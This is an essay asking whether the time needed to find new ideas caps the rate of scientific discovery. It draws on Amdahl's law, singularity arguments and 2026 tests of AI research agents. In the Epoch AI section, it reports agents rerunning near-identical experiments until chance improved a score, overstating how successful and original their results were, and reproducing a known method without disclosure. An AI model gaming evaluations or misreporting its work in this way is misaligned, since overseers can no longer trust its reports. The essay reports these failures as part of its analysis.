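# Whether the Rate of Scientific Discovery Has a Ceiling, and What That Would Mean for the Singularity

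## The question, and the words needed to ask it

To make a scientific discovery, researchers must find an idea worth testing, then test and refine it until other people accept the result. Faster computers, automated laboratories and AI systems may shorten either step, but not necessarily both equally. Suppose researchers could test ideas ever faster, but finding a new idea still took about as long as it does now. Could the number of discoveries per year grow without limit, or would the time needed to find ideas cap it?

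The answer matters for forecasts of a technological singularity, a hypothetical period in which machines that improve machines advance technology at a runaway pace. Writers use "progress", "growth" and "singularity" in several senses, and a cap on the rate of discovery may rule out a forecast in one sense but not in another.

### The discovery cycle

Penicillin is a convenient example because most of its steps have dates. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, had been looking since the First World War for substances that kill bacteria, and found a weak one, lysozyme, in 1921. In September 1928 he noticed that a mould had destroyed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. This suggested an idea worth testing, that something in the mould might cure infections.

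The decisive test came at Oxford on 25 May 1940, when Howard Florey's team infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning, only the four treated mice were alive. Refining the treatment took longer. The first patient to receive a course of the drug, a policeman named Albert Alexander, improved in February 1941 but died in March after the supply ran out. British and American researchers then looked for better strains of mould and better ways to grow them, and by June 1944 the Allies had enough penicillin for the soldiers wounded in Normandy. Resistant bacteria later gave chemists a new problem, and the cycle started again.

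Two terms describe the cycle. Idea time, written g, is the time one mind or system needs to produce one new idea worth testing. Test time, written s, is the time it takes to test an idea and refine it into an accepted result. For penicillin, g was perhaps seven years, counting from Fleming's discovery of lysozyme, and s was about five, from the start of the Oxford work in 1939 to mass production in 1944. Both figures are rough, and g would be longer if counted from Fleming's work during the First World War. Sixteen years passed between the culture plate and the Normandy landings because hardly anyone pursued penicillin as a drug for most of the 1930s, a gap that neither g nor s includes.

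### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

- The stock of discoveries is the number made so far.
- The rate of discovery is the number made per unit of time. A ceiling on the rate is a value that it cannot exceed, however much the other steps speed up.
- The growth rate of capability is the yearly increase in capability as a proportion of its present level. Capability, written A, stands for whatever measure of knowledge, technology or machine ability a writer says is growing.
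- The delay before any one discovery is the time from the start of work on it to the accepted result.

Suppose a field starts with 100 discoveries and adds exactly ten each year. It will have 200 after ten years and 1,100 after a century. A constant rate puts no upper limit on the stock of discoveries, but each year's addition is proportionally smaller, falling from 10% of the existing stock in the first year to less than 1% in the hundredth. Shestakova (2018), in *To the question of the limits of progress*, likewise measures the speed of progress in events per unit of time and concludes that acceleration can stop while progress continues, though the limits in that argument are human adaptability and profit, not idea time.

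How capability, A, grows depends on how much each discovery changes it. If each discovery adds a fixed amount, A rises linearly with the stock of discoveries. If each raises A by 1%, ten a year compound to about 10.5% annual growth, and over the century A multiplies nearly 21,000-fold while the stock grows elevenfold. So a field's rate of discovery can stay at its ceiling for a hundred years while capability grows exponentially.

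Steady scientific progress is a straight line if measured by the number of findings, but an exponential if measured in percentages. Accounts of real science differ in which measure they use. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, the economist Michael Webb prefers percentages, at least for computer chips, because a new material that makes transistors 5% smaller along one dimension lets engineers fit 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) includes Rescher's law in its survey of growth models. This law counts findings instead, and holds that the total number of first-rate findings rises only with the logarithm of investment, so exponentially growing budgets produce them at a constant rate.

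The choice of scale for A causes a similar problem. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, and the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is the natural one.

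Delay is also separate from the rate of discovery. Ten laboratories that each need five years per discovery, with staggered starts, make two discoveries a year between them. Twenty make four a year, but each discovery still takes five years. Nor does a shrinking delay show that progress is limitless, though some people take it that way. Francis Heylighen's *The Socio-technological Singularity* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1997, revised 2002) describes a chart by Peter Peeters of how long a dozen fundamental discoveries took to reach practical use. The points slope downwards, and the line through them reaches zero in the year 2000. Heylighen points out that even instant application of every invention would not make scientific progress infinite.

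### Four kinds of growth

The table shows four quantities that all start at 1. Each follows the simplest rule that produces its kind of growth, and none of the rules is a forecast.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | Double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
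| Super-exponential, without a singularity | Double once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | about 2.1 billion |
| Singular | Divide 4 by the number of years left until year 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | no finite value | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, so its percentage growth rate falls as the total rises. Exponential growth keeps that rate constant. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Singular growth passes every finite level before some finite date, so its graph has a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never reaches.

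Singular growth is thus an extreme case of super-exponential growth. Ord traces the mistake of treating the two as the same to an equation popular in economics-inspired models of AI progress, under which any growth faster than exponential is singular. In general, growth can be super-exponential without being singular. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but still be finite on every date.

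The singular row also grows slowly for most of the four years. At year 3 it is level with the linear row. It reaches 40 at year 3.9 and 400 at year 3.99, and it overtakes the super-exponential row only about an hour before the fourth year ends. Anyone who had only the first few values could easily misjudge which kind of curve they belonged to.

Principia Cybernetica Web explains that a curve is a hyperbola, the simplest kind of singular curve, if dividing 1 by each value gives results that fall along a straight line. In the table, these results are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. World population roughly followed a hyperbola for a very long time, and extending its line to zero gives a date around 2035, when the number of people would be infinite. But population growth slowed, and Sandberg notes that the figures have not fitted the curve since 1970. The hyperbola still has some value as a description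 of earlier centuries. Sandberg and Ord both hold that a model with a singularity can fit well over a long period, but that something left out of the model has to take over before the date when the value would become infinite.

### Good and Vinge

The singularity claim usually starts from a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

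The argument concerns what a machine could design. It gives no estimate of how long a round of design would take, and it doesn't claim that anything becomes infinite. Good expected the design of the first machine to come from ordinary scientific method, which the paper describes as successive approximation by speculation, theory and experiment. This is close to the discovery cycle above. Good left open whether later machines would also have to wait for experiments, and declined to guess what principles ultraintelligent designers would use.

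The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought speed into the discussion in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such intelligence drove progress, progress would be much faster and would probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

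Vinge supported this with an analogy. Natural selection tries out changes in the world, one generation at a time. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than we do would gain a similar advantage over us. In terms of the discovery cycle, the analogy mainly concerns testing ideas faster and with fewer resources. It does not address how quickly the machines would come up with ideas worth testing.

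Vinge did describe how the prediction might fail. Hardware improvement could level off because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work behind it, which would make the thinking step the limit. Computers would be very powerful but there would be no runaway, an outcome Vinge called both a golden age and an end of progress.

The "still-shorter time scale" is an extra assumption in addition to Good's argument. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on AI systems that improve themselves, notes that a larger gain in one generation of systems does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner. The loop time is the time for one round of the loop in which a better system helps build its successor, and it can stay the same while the systems keep improving.

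### Three meanings of "singularity"

Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. The three that matter most here are close to the strict, moderate and loose senses that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes in *The Singularity* (2010).

In the strict sense, a singularity occurs when some quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Chalmers illustrates this by combining Good's idea with an argument about computer speed that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In his example, a machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor does the same in half the time. The rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many rounds take exactly 4 years. The first ten take 3.996 years and yield a machine 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent. The total is finite only because every part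 of each round keeps shrinking. If one day in each round could not be shortened, infinitely many rounds would take forever.

Hardly anyone predicts this outcome. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to stop the process, and Sandberg writes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. Heylighen reads Vinge as predicting infinite knowledge in a finite time, but this seems to be a misreading, since Vinge wrote in 1993 of "an exponential runaway", and exponential growth isn't infinite at any finite time. Ord observes, however, that some measures can become infinite without anything impossible happening. For example, the average time between a machine's errors becomes infinite when the machine stops making errors, which only means that its reliability has reached 100%.

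The moderate meaning of "singularity" is Good's intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability far past the human level, caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Chalmers treats this as the core sense of the word. It doesn't require ability to become infinite or to follow a particular curve, so the claim would still be right if ability rose rapidly and then flattened out at some physical limit.

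The loose meaning of "singularity" is change too fast for people to follow, which is close to what Vinge meant by "a point where our models must be discarded". It mixes two different reasons for losing track. Events may come too quickly, or the minds behind them may be too clever to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), illustrates the second with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it does. Yudkowsky also complains that people lump the meanings of "singularity" together even though their bolder versions conflict. For example, a forecaster who uses smooth curves to date the inventions of 2099 can't also hold that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable.

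Fast enough progress counts as a singularity in the loose sense, whatever the shape of the curve. Ord considers a case in which AI makes its own development run ten times faster along the path it would have taken anyway. Nothing would become infinite, and linear progress would stay linear, but people would have to absorb a decade of AI progress every year.

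## The argument that one slow step limits the whole

### Shestakova's plateau

Shestakova, a visiting professor at Norwich University when she wrote, compares the speed of technological progress to the current in an electrical circuit that contains a coil. After someone switches the circuit on, the current climbs to a certain value and stays there. She thinks that forecasters of a singularity, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, see only the climb and mistakenly expect it to continue forever. Since the current levels off within two or three time constants (a time constant is the time in which the gap between the current and its final value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7), she expects progress to stop accelerating fairly soon.

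The analogy is weaker than it looks. The current in such a circuit rises fastest when the circuit is switched on and ever more slowly afterwards, so it never goes through the accelerating phase that she wants to explain. The current also levels off because of the circuit's resistance, and for the analogy to hold, technology would need something that plays the same role.

Shestakova proposes profit as the limiting factor, since she considers it the main and perhaps the only motive for technological development. If new products appear too often, people can't adapt to one before the next arrives, and making the next one becomes unprofitable. She leaves the exact minimum interval between products to marketing experts, but imagines a maximum rate on the scale of "several events per year". She adds that rapid change shortens the period over which investors can plan, and that they will stop investing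 if it becomes too short. This limit applies only partly to military research, because governments will pay for it without expecting a profit, although they too have budgets and planning horizons.

Shestakova also remarks that years or decades can pass between a scientist thinking of an invention and its realisation, but this delay comes after the idea. The limit she has in mind is how fast people can absorb finished products, which is neither idea time (g) nor test time (s). Because nobody has to buy a theorem, this limit might slow the launch of new telephones without slowing the proof of new theorems.

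### A ceiling from idea time

There is another way to reach a plateau, which needs no assumptions about buyers:

1. Every discovery needs a new idea.
2. Producing a new idea takes at least a time g.
3. Better technology speeds up testing and refinement, but does not shorten g.
4. So the rate of discovery cannot exceed 1/g, however fast testing becomes.

Assume that one mind or system works on one idea at a time and, for now, that every idea succeeds. A discovery originally takes g + s. If testing and refinement become k times as fast, it takes g + s/k, and the rate of discovery is 1/(g + s/k). As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero, so the rate approaches 1/g but never exceeds it. The speedup therefore cannot exceed (g + s)/g.

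Suppose that an idea takes two weeks and testing it takes eight.

| How many times as fast testing becomes (k) | Time per discovery | Discoveries per year | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 10 weeks | 5.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 weeks | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3 weeks | 17.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.08 weeks | 25 | 4.8 |
| Infinity | 2 weeks | 26 | 5 |

Most of the benefit of faster testing comes from the first speedups. Doubling the speed saves four weeks per discovery, while going from a hundredfold speedup to instant testing saves about 13 hours.

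The cap depends on how long testing took to begin with. For penicillin, g was very roughly seven years and s five, so instant testing would have made the whole process only 1.7 times as fast. If testing had taken 70 years and the idea still seven, instant testing would have made the process 11 times as fast. A field can therefore accelerate a great deal before it nears its cap, and its past acceleration is weak evidence of how much room is left.

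The researcher in the table stops thinking while the tests run. A team could instead test one idea while its leader looks for the next, so that the slower step alone sets the pace. With the same figures, the team would make a discovery every eight weeks at first, and every two weeks once testing was four times as fast. Speeding up testing further would not raise the rate. Overlapping the steps lets the team reach the ceiling with a smaller improvement in testing, but the ceiling is still 1/g.

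### When most ideas fail

Let p be the share of tested ideas that turn into discoveries. A discovery then takes 1/p attempts on average, and each attempt lasts g + s/k. The rate of discovery is therefore p/(g + s/k), and its ceiling is p/g. If one idea in four succeeds, the researcher in the table needs an average of 40 weeks per discovery before testing speeds up and eight weeks with instant testing. The ceiling is then 6.5 discoveries a year, compared with 26 if every idea succeeded.

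The share can be much lower than that. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent search for ways to train a small language model faster. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 experiments. If every experiment had succeeded, the agent would have found 35 times as many improvements while running experiments at the same speed. This is the largest gain possible from raising the success share, because p cannot exceed 1. For the same reason, p/g cannot exceed 1/g.

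Researchers can raise p/g by choosing better problems, so that the same two weeks produce a more promising idea. They can also refine a failing idea until it works. Faster testing may help both by shortening each test and by letting researchers try enough variants to rescue ideas they would once have abandoned. If these rescues raised p from one in four to 1 while testing became instant, a discovery would take two weeks instead of 40, a twentyfold speedup. With p still at one in four, instant testing would give a fivefold speedup.

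Discarding weak ideas before testing them, by contrast, does not raise the ceiling. It raises the share of tested ideas that succeed, but g is the time it takes to produce an idea worth testing, so g lengthens in the same proportion. If a perfect and instant filter removed the three in four ideas that would fail, p would rise to 1 and g would rise from two weeks to eight. At the original speed of testing, a discovery would take 16 weeks instead of 40. But the ceiling would stay at one discovery every eight weeks, because the researcher would still have to think of four ideas to get a good one.

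### Amdahl's law

Computer designers have known this arithmetic since the 1960s. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the view that computing could advance significantly only by linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions computers executed in production runs were for managing data, or "housekeeping", and this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed sequential, so extra processors could not divide it. Amdahl thought that a specialised machine might halve it, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. He concluded that throughput could reach at most "five to seven times" the sequential rate.

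Amdahl's paper has no equations, but its numbers are easy to derive. If housekeeping falls from 40% to 20% of the original work and everything else takes no time, the job runs five times as fast. Cutting housekeeping to a third of its original level would leave about 13% of the work, and the job could run 7.5 times as fast. In the table above, the idea takes two of the ten weeks, which is also 20%, so the maximum speedup is again five.

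For the general rule, write f for the share of the original time taken by the step that does not speed up. Here f is g/(g + s). If the rest becomes k times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k),

which approaches 1/f as k grows. The success share doesn't appear in the formula. If p stays the same, it slows the process equally before and after the change, so it cancels out.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula with the number of processors in place of k, and objects to how people had used it. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three programs whose sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. By the formula, these programs should have run about 110 to 200 times as fast as on one processor. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021, which it achieved by making the problems bigger to suit the machine.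 Gustafson points out that people with a more powerful computer seldom run the same job in less time. They run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, and the sequential part hardly grows.

A laboratory could similarly keep spending eight weeks on testing each idea after getting equipment 100 times as fast. Each idea would get what used to be 800 weeks of testing, and by Gustafson's measure the laboratory would be working about 80 times as fast as before. It would still make one discovery every ten weeks. Gustafson's objection therefore doesn't lift the ceiling on the number of discoveries, though that number may be the wrong thing to count if extra testing makes each discovery more valuable.

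### Insight as the slow step

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to science, with something close to idea time as the slow step. The model treats a task as a long series of decisions. A certain share of these are new to the AI system, and for those a person has to say what is wanted. In science, Liang argues, the equivalent of these new decisions is a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the results of the one before. If insight makes up about 10% of scientific labour and routine work the other 90%, science can become at most about ten times as fast.

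Liang connects this to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. The two match less closely than Liang suggests. A tenfold speedup turns a century into ten years, but five years would require a twentyfold speedup and an insight share of only 5%. The 10% figure is also illustrative, not measured.

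Liang does not claim that the time needed for an insight is fixed. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a human researcher could produce a year's worth of insights in a few days, so the tenfold cap applies only if thinking stays at its present speed. Liang also identifies a likely way for the model to fail. If AI systems could learn during a task, the share of decisions that were new to them would shrink as the work went on, and a formula that assumes a constant share would no longer apply.

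A different difficulty comes from a dispute over *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI speeds up AI research by factors that rise from 5 to 2,000 as the systems improve. To show why a slow step need not hold progress back, the forecasters imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no faster at running them. They argue that even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time at the start, better choices could more than double the pace of progress. This is compatible with Amdahl's law, which caps the number of experiments at twice the old rate but does not limit how often they succeed or how much each one is worth.

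*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* replies that AI research includes many activities, and that a gain in one cannot always make up for slowness in another. For research to run 2,000 times faster, almost every activity would have to speed up or become less necessary. An activity that takes just 0.1% of the time today and does neither would cap the speedup at 1,000. In the discussion below the essay, however, its author conceded that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding. The forecasters had meant their milestones to cover everything that researchers and engineers do to improve AI systems at AI research, so a system with one badly lagging skill would not yet have reached them. This definition answers the objection, but it leaves open how long it would take to build a system that reaches the milestones.

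### Instant ideas and fixed tests

The same arithmetic applies when the slow step is something other than thinking. If the researcher in the table had ideas instantly but still needed eight weeks to test each one, a discovery would take eight weeks instead of ten. The ceiling would be 1/s, or 6.5 discoveries a year, and the speedup could never exceed 1.25.

Karpathy's agent worked under roughly these conditions. According to VentureBeat, it changed the training program, ran the experiment for a fixed time, typically five minutes, and kept the change if the model improved. Even an agent that thought instantly could run only 12 such experiments an hour, one after another. Karpathy's agent completed 126 in one overnight run, which would take ten and a half hours at five minutes each. If they ran one at a time and for the full five minutes, the agent can't have spent much of the night thinking,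 and thinking faster would have gained it very little.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) apply the same calculation to a hypothetical three-year project. They assume 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are biological waiting, such as time for cells to grow, which nothing can shorten. If the mental work becomes 100 times as fast and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project shrinks from 36 months to 3.6, and the waiting grows from 8% of the total to 83%. Even if all the other work were instant, the three months of waiting would remain, so the project could never be more than 12 times as fast.

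Other writers calculate very different maximum speedups because they assume different shares of the work could be sped up by AI. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a biomedical project. Doing both 100 times as fast would shorten the project by less than 5%. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address 90% of what holds back pure mathematics but only 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which gives maximum speedups of 10 times and about 1.4 times. Duraisamy adds that these shares could change once AI passes some threshold, for instance if it helped build tools that removed physical bottlenecks.

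Blekhman and Liang agree on the formula but disagree about whether thinking is the slow step. Liang treats insight as the tenth of the work that stays slow, while Blekhman places forming hypotheses in the small part that AI has already made fast and sees the rest of the project as the bottleneck. They may have different kinds of idea in mind, since a hypothesis drawn from published findings is easier to produce than a conceptual breakthrough. We can't tell from the formula or the assumed percentages which kind matters more for a given field.

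A step that is slow now can sometimes be shortened. If ideas come j times as fast and tests run k times as fast, a discovery takes g/j + s/k. With both steps 100 times as fast, the ten weeks in the table become about 17 hours, and if neither step has a minimum duration, there is no ceiling. If a step does have a minimum, that minimum sets the ceiling even if the step takes up little of the total time today, as the three months of waiting do in the biomedical example.

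### What the argument assumes

The derivation of 1/g is valid, so anyone who rejects the ceiling has to reject one of its assumptions. There are four:

- Idea time is fixed. If g fell from two weeks to one, the ceiling in the table would double to 52 discoveries a year, and if g could keep falling without limit, the ceiling would keep rising. The argument needs a minimum that no tool, training or faster machine can get below.
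- Ideas come one at a time. If n minds worked independently and never had the same idea twice, their combined ceiling would be n/g. How close real teams can get to this depends on how much of the work must happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that at any given moment only a finite number of researchers can work together productively.
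- Nothing can substitute for the slow step. The argument charges every discovery the full g, however cheap testing becomes. But a laboratory that could test a million compounds for almost nothing might simply try them all, and would then need one idea for the whole search instead of one for each compound.
- Discoveries are of constant worth. The ceiling limits how many discoveries there are, and limits progress only if their average value doesn't rise. When Karpathy applied the agent's 20 improvements to a larger model, training became 11% faster, or roughly half a percent per improvement. Twenty improvements of 5% each, found at the same rate, would have made training more than two and a half times as fast.

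## Is the time needed for a new idea fixed?

### What counts as an idea

People use the word "idea" for at least three things, which take anywhere from a fraction of a second to most of a career to produce.

A candidate is any possible answer, good or bad. Computers can produce candidates about as fast as they can write them down. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems have already generated millions of candidate crystal structures, doing in days what would once have taken decades of screening.

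An idea worth testing is a candidate that somebody has enough reason to believe in to justify a test. One example is Fleming's thought that something in the mould might cure infections. Idea time, g, is the time needed for a new idea of this kind.

A new framing changes which questions people ask, or which answers they consider possible. In 1982 Dan Shechtman, a materials scientist, saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers thought no crystal could produce. The explanation was that atoms can form an orderly pattern that never exactly repeats. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after his discovery.

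The faster an idea can be tested, the less promising it has to be to be worth testing. Almost any plausible change is worth trying when a test takes five minutes, as it did for Karpathy's agent, but few ideas justify a three-year clinical trial. Faster testing can therefore shorten idea time, which the argument for the ceiling leaves out. However, this raises the ceiling only slightly, because the extra ideas are less likely to succeed. Researchers save only the time they used to spend choosing between ideas that they can now just try.

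Counting candidates also overstates how many different ideas a machine produces. Bisht and colleagues had 12 leading AI models from four providers generate hypotheses in two areas of natural science, and found that the hypotheses converged on similar meanings. A model that writes a hypothesis in a few seconds may need far longer to write one that the other models haven't. The researchers attribute the similarity to a stage of training that rewards answers human raters like, which pulls a model towards the consensus. They limit their argument to the natural sciences and do not dispute that machines can make discoveries on their own in mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds.

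### Idea time over a human career

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton spent decades studying the careers of scientists, scholars and artists. In his model, which he published in 1984 and extended in *Creative Productivity* (1997), creative people start with a stock of potential, gradually turn it into ideas, and gradually turn the ideas into finished work. He calls the two steps ideation and elaboration, and they roughly match the two parts of the discovery cycle. The number of works a person finishes per year is

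works per year = [abm / (b − a)] × (e^(−at) − e^(−bt)).

Here t is the number of years since the career began, and m is the number of works the person would finish if the career never ended. The ideation rate, a, is the rate at which remaining potential turns into ideas, and the elaboration rate, b, is the rate at which unfinished ideas turn into works. Simonton's typical values are a = 0.04, b = 0.05 and m = 305. With these values, output rises quickly, peaks at about five works a year after 22 years, and then slowly declines.

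The table shows what these values imply for idea time.

| Years since the career began | New ideas per year | Average time between ideas | Works finished per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 30 days | 0 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 45 days | 3.9 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 67 days | 5.0 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 99 days | 4.8 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 148 days | 4.1 |

Simonton fitted the curve to counts that another psychologist, Wayne Dennis, published in 1966. Dennis had recorded the output, decade by decade, of 738 people who lived to at least 79. The curve follows the counts closely, with different rates for different fields. For example, poets and mathematicians tend to peak early and historians late.

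The model's best support for a fixed idea time is Simonton's interpretation of the rates. He thinks a and b depend on the kind of material people in a field have to think about, and m depends on the person. On this view, a chemist with a faster laboratory would still turn potential into ideas at the usual rate for chemists. He also holds that the share of a person's works that become important stays about the same throughout a career, so experience doesn't make up for having fewer ideas by making each more likely to succeed.

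But even if Simonton is right that the ideation rate is fixed, the time needed for a new idea doubles about every 17 years of a career. It also varies between people, since someone with ten times the potential has ideas ten times as often.

Using the model to measure idea time has two further problems. Swapping a and b in the equation gives the same curve, so we can't tell from counts of finished works whether finding ideas or working them out is the slower step. And an elaboration rate of 0.05 means that the average idea takes 20 years to become a finished work, which is hard to believe for scientists who publish several papers a year. The equation describes well how output changes over a career, but its two rates probably don't measure how long anyone takes to have an idea or to finish one.

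### Hundreds of proofs in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

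The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

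These figures allow a rough estimate of how fast the model makes discoveries, if we assume that three hours of computing take three hours of elapsed time and that failed attempts took as long as successful ones. The model then spent 12,000 hours on 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or one for every 32 hours. A single copy running day and night would produce about 270 such results a year, compared with five works in the best year of Simonton's typical career. OpenAI has not said how long the failures took, so the true figure could be quite different. The 32 hours include writing the proof as well as finding it, so the time spent on ideas alone would be shorter.

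Idea time also differs enormously from problem to problem. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier OpenAI release, put the cost of finding solutions to ten problems at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The two figures may not count the same things, but they suggest a gap of at least ten thousandfold. The October release also had an outlier, a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing.

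The zeta paper looks more like a skilful combination of known ideas than a new framing. It proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, where mathematicians could previously exclude only a thin, narrowing region. But it describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and one commentator whom Leech and colleagues quote saw "nothing much" original in it.

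Another paper in the release comes closer to a new framing. It concerns whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the same question for whole numbers in 1970. They could not extend the answer to fractions because nobody could find a formula of the right type that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a formula, so the model got around an obstacle that had stopped specialists for decades, though people had already posed the question.

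The premise that better technology does not shorten the time needed for a new idea is therefore false for at least one large class of discoveries. When people have stated a problem precisely and a proof would settle it, a machine can often find a working approach within hours. However, the model failed to solve most of the 4,000 problems, so this doesn't show that every problem can be solved with a few more hours of thinking.

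### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested something closer to ordinary science, where nobody has written down the exact question and experiments give noisy results. The group asked AI agents to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on a large body of text. It then compared the agents' methods with one that people had recently invented and the agents had never seen.

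The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Suppose a model writes a program that crashes. In simpler methods, the model learns only that the attempt failed. In this one, a second copy of the model uses the error message to reassess every step of the attempt, and the first copy learns from the reassessment. The method needs no stronger teacher model and no extra attempts.

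Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to beat a strong existing method. The models had no internet access and had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next themselves.

Neither agent came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they reported their results as more successful and original than they were.

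Epoch AI could partly check whether finding an idea was the hard part, because newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training came out before the group finished writing up the test. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also started to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they didn't have to think of it. Slow idea generation therefore can't fully explain their low scores.

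The test was also harder than it may look, because Epoch AI chose its human method after that method had succeeded. Most human teams that set out to invent a training method probably don't produce one as good. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and the same computing time. The test shows that 3,000 hours of computing were not enough on this occasion, but it can't be used to estimate the agents' idea time, because neither agent found a comparable idea before its budget ran out.

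Other evidence from AI research supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from research not yet published and asked the original researchers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. The failures recurred with a second model and different supporting software. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the study came from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, and that its co-authors recorded their predictions before the runs. However, the study covered only two questions, and researchers who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly.

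The AI company Prime Intellect also ran agents on a research task without internet access, because it suspected that in earlier runs they had focused too much on other people's work. The agents differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None invented a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked best all resembled ones in the literature.

Anthropic's account of its models fits this. According to the news site The Decoder, the company says that Claude can now handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people make fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction. If so, machines already supply many of the ideas worth testing in AI research, though the company doesn't claim that they supply the paradigm shifts.

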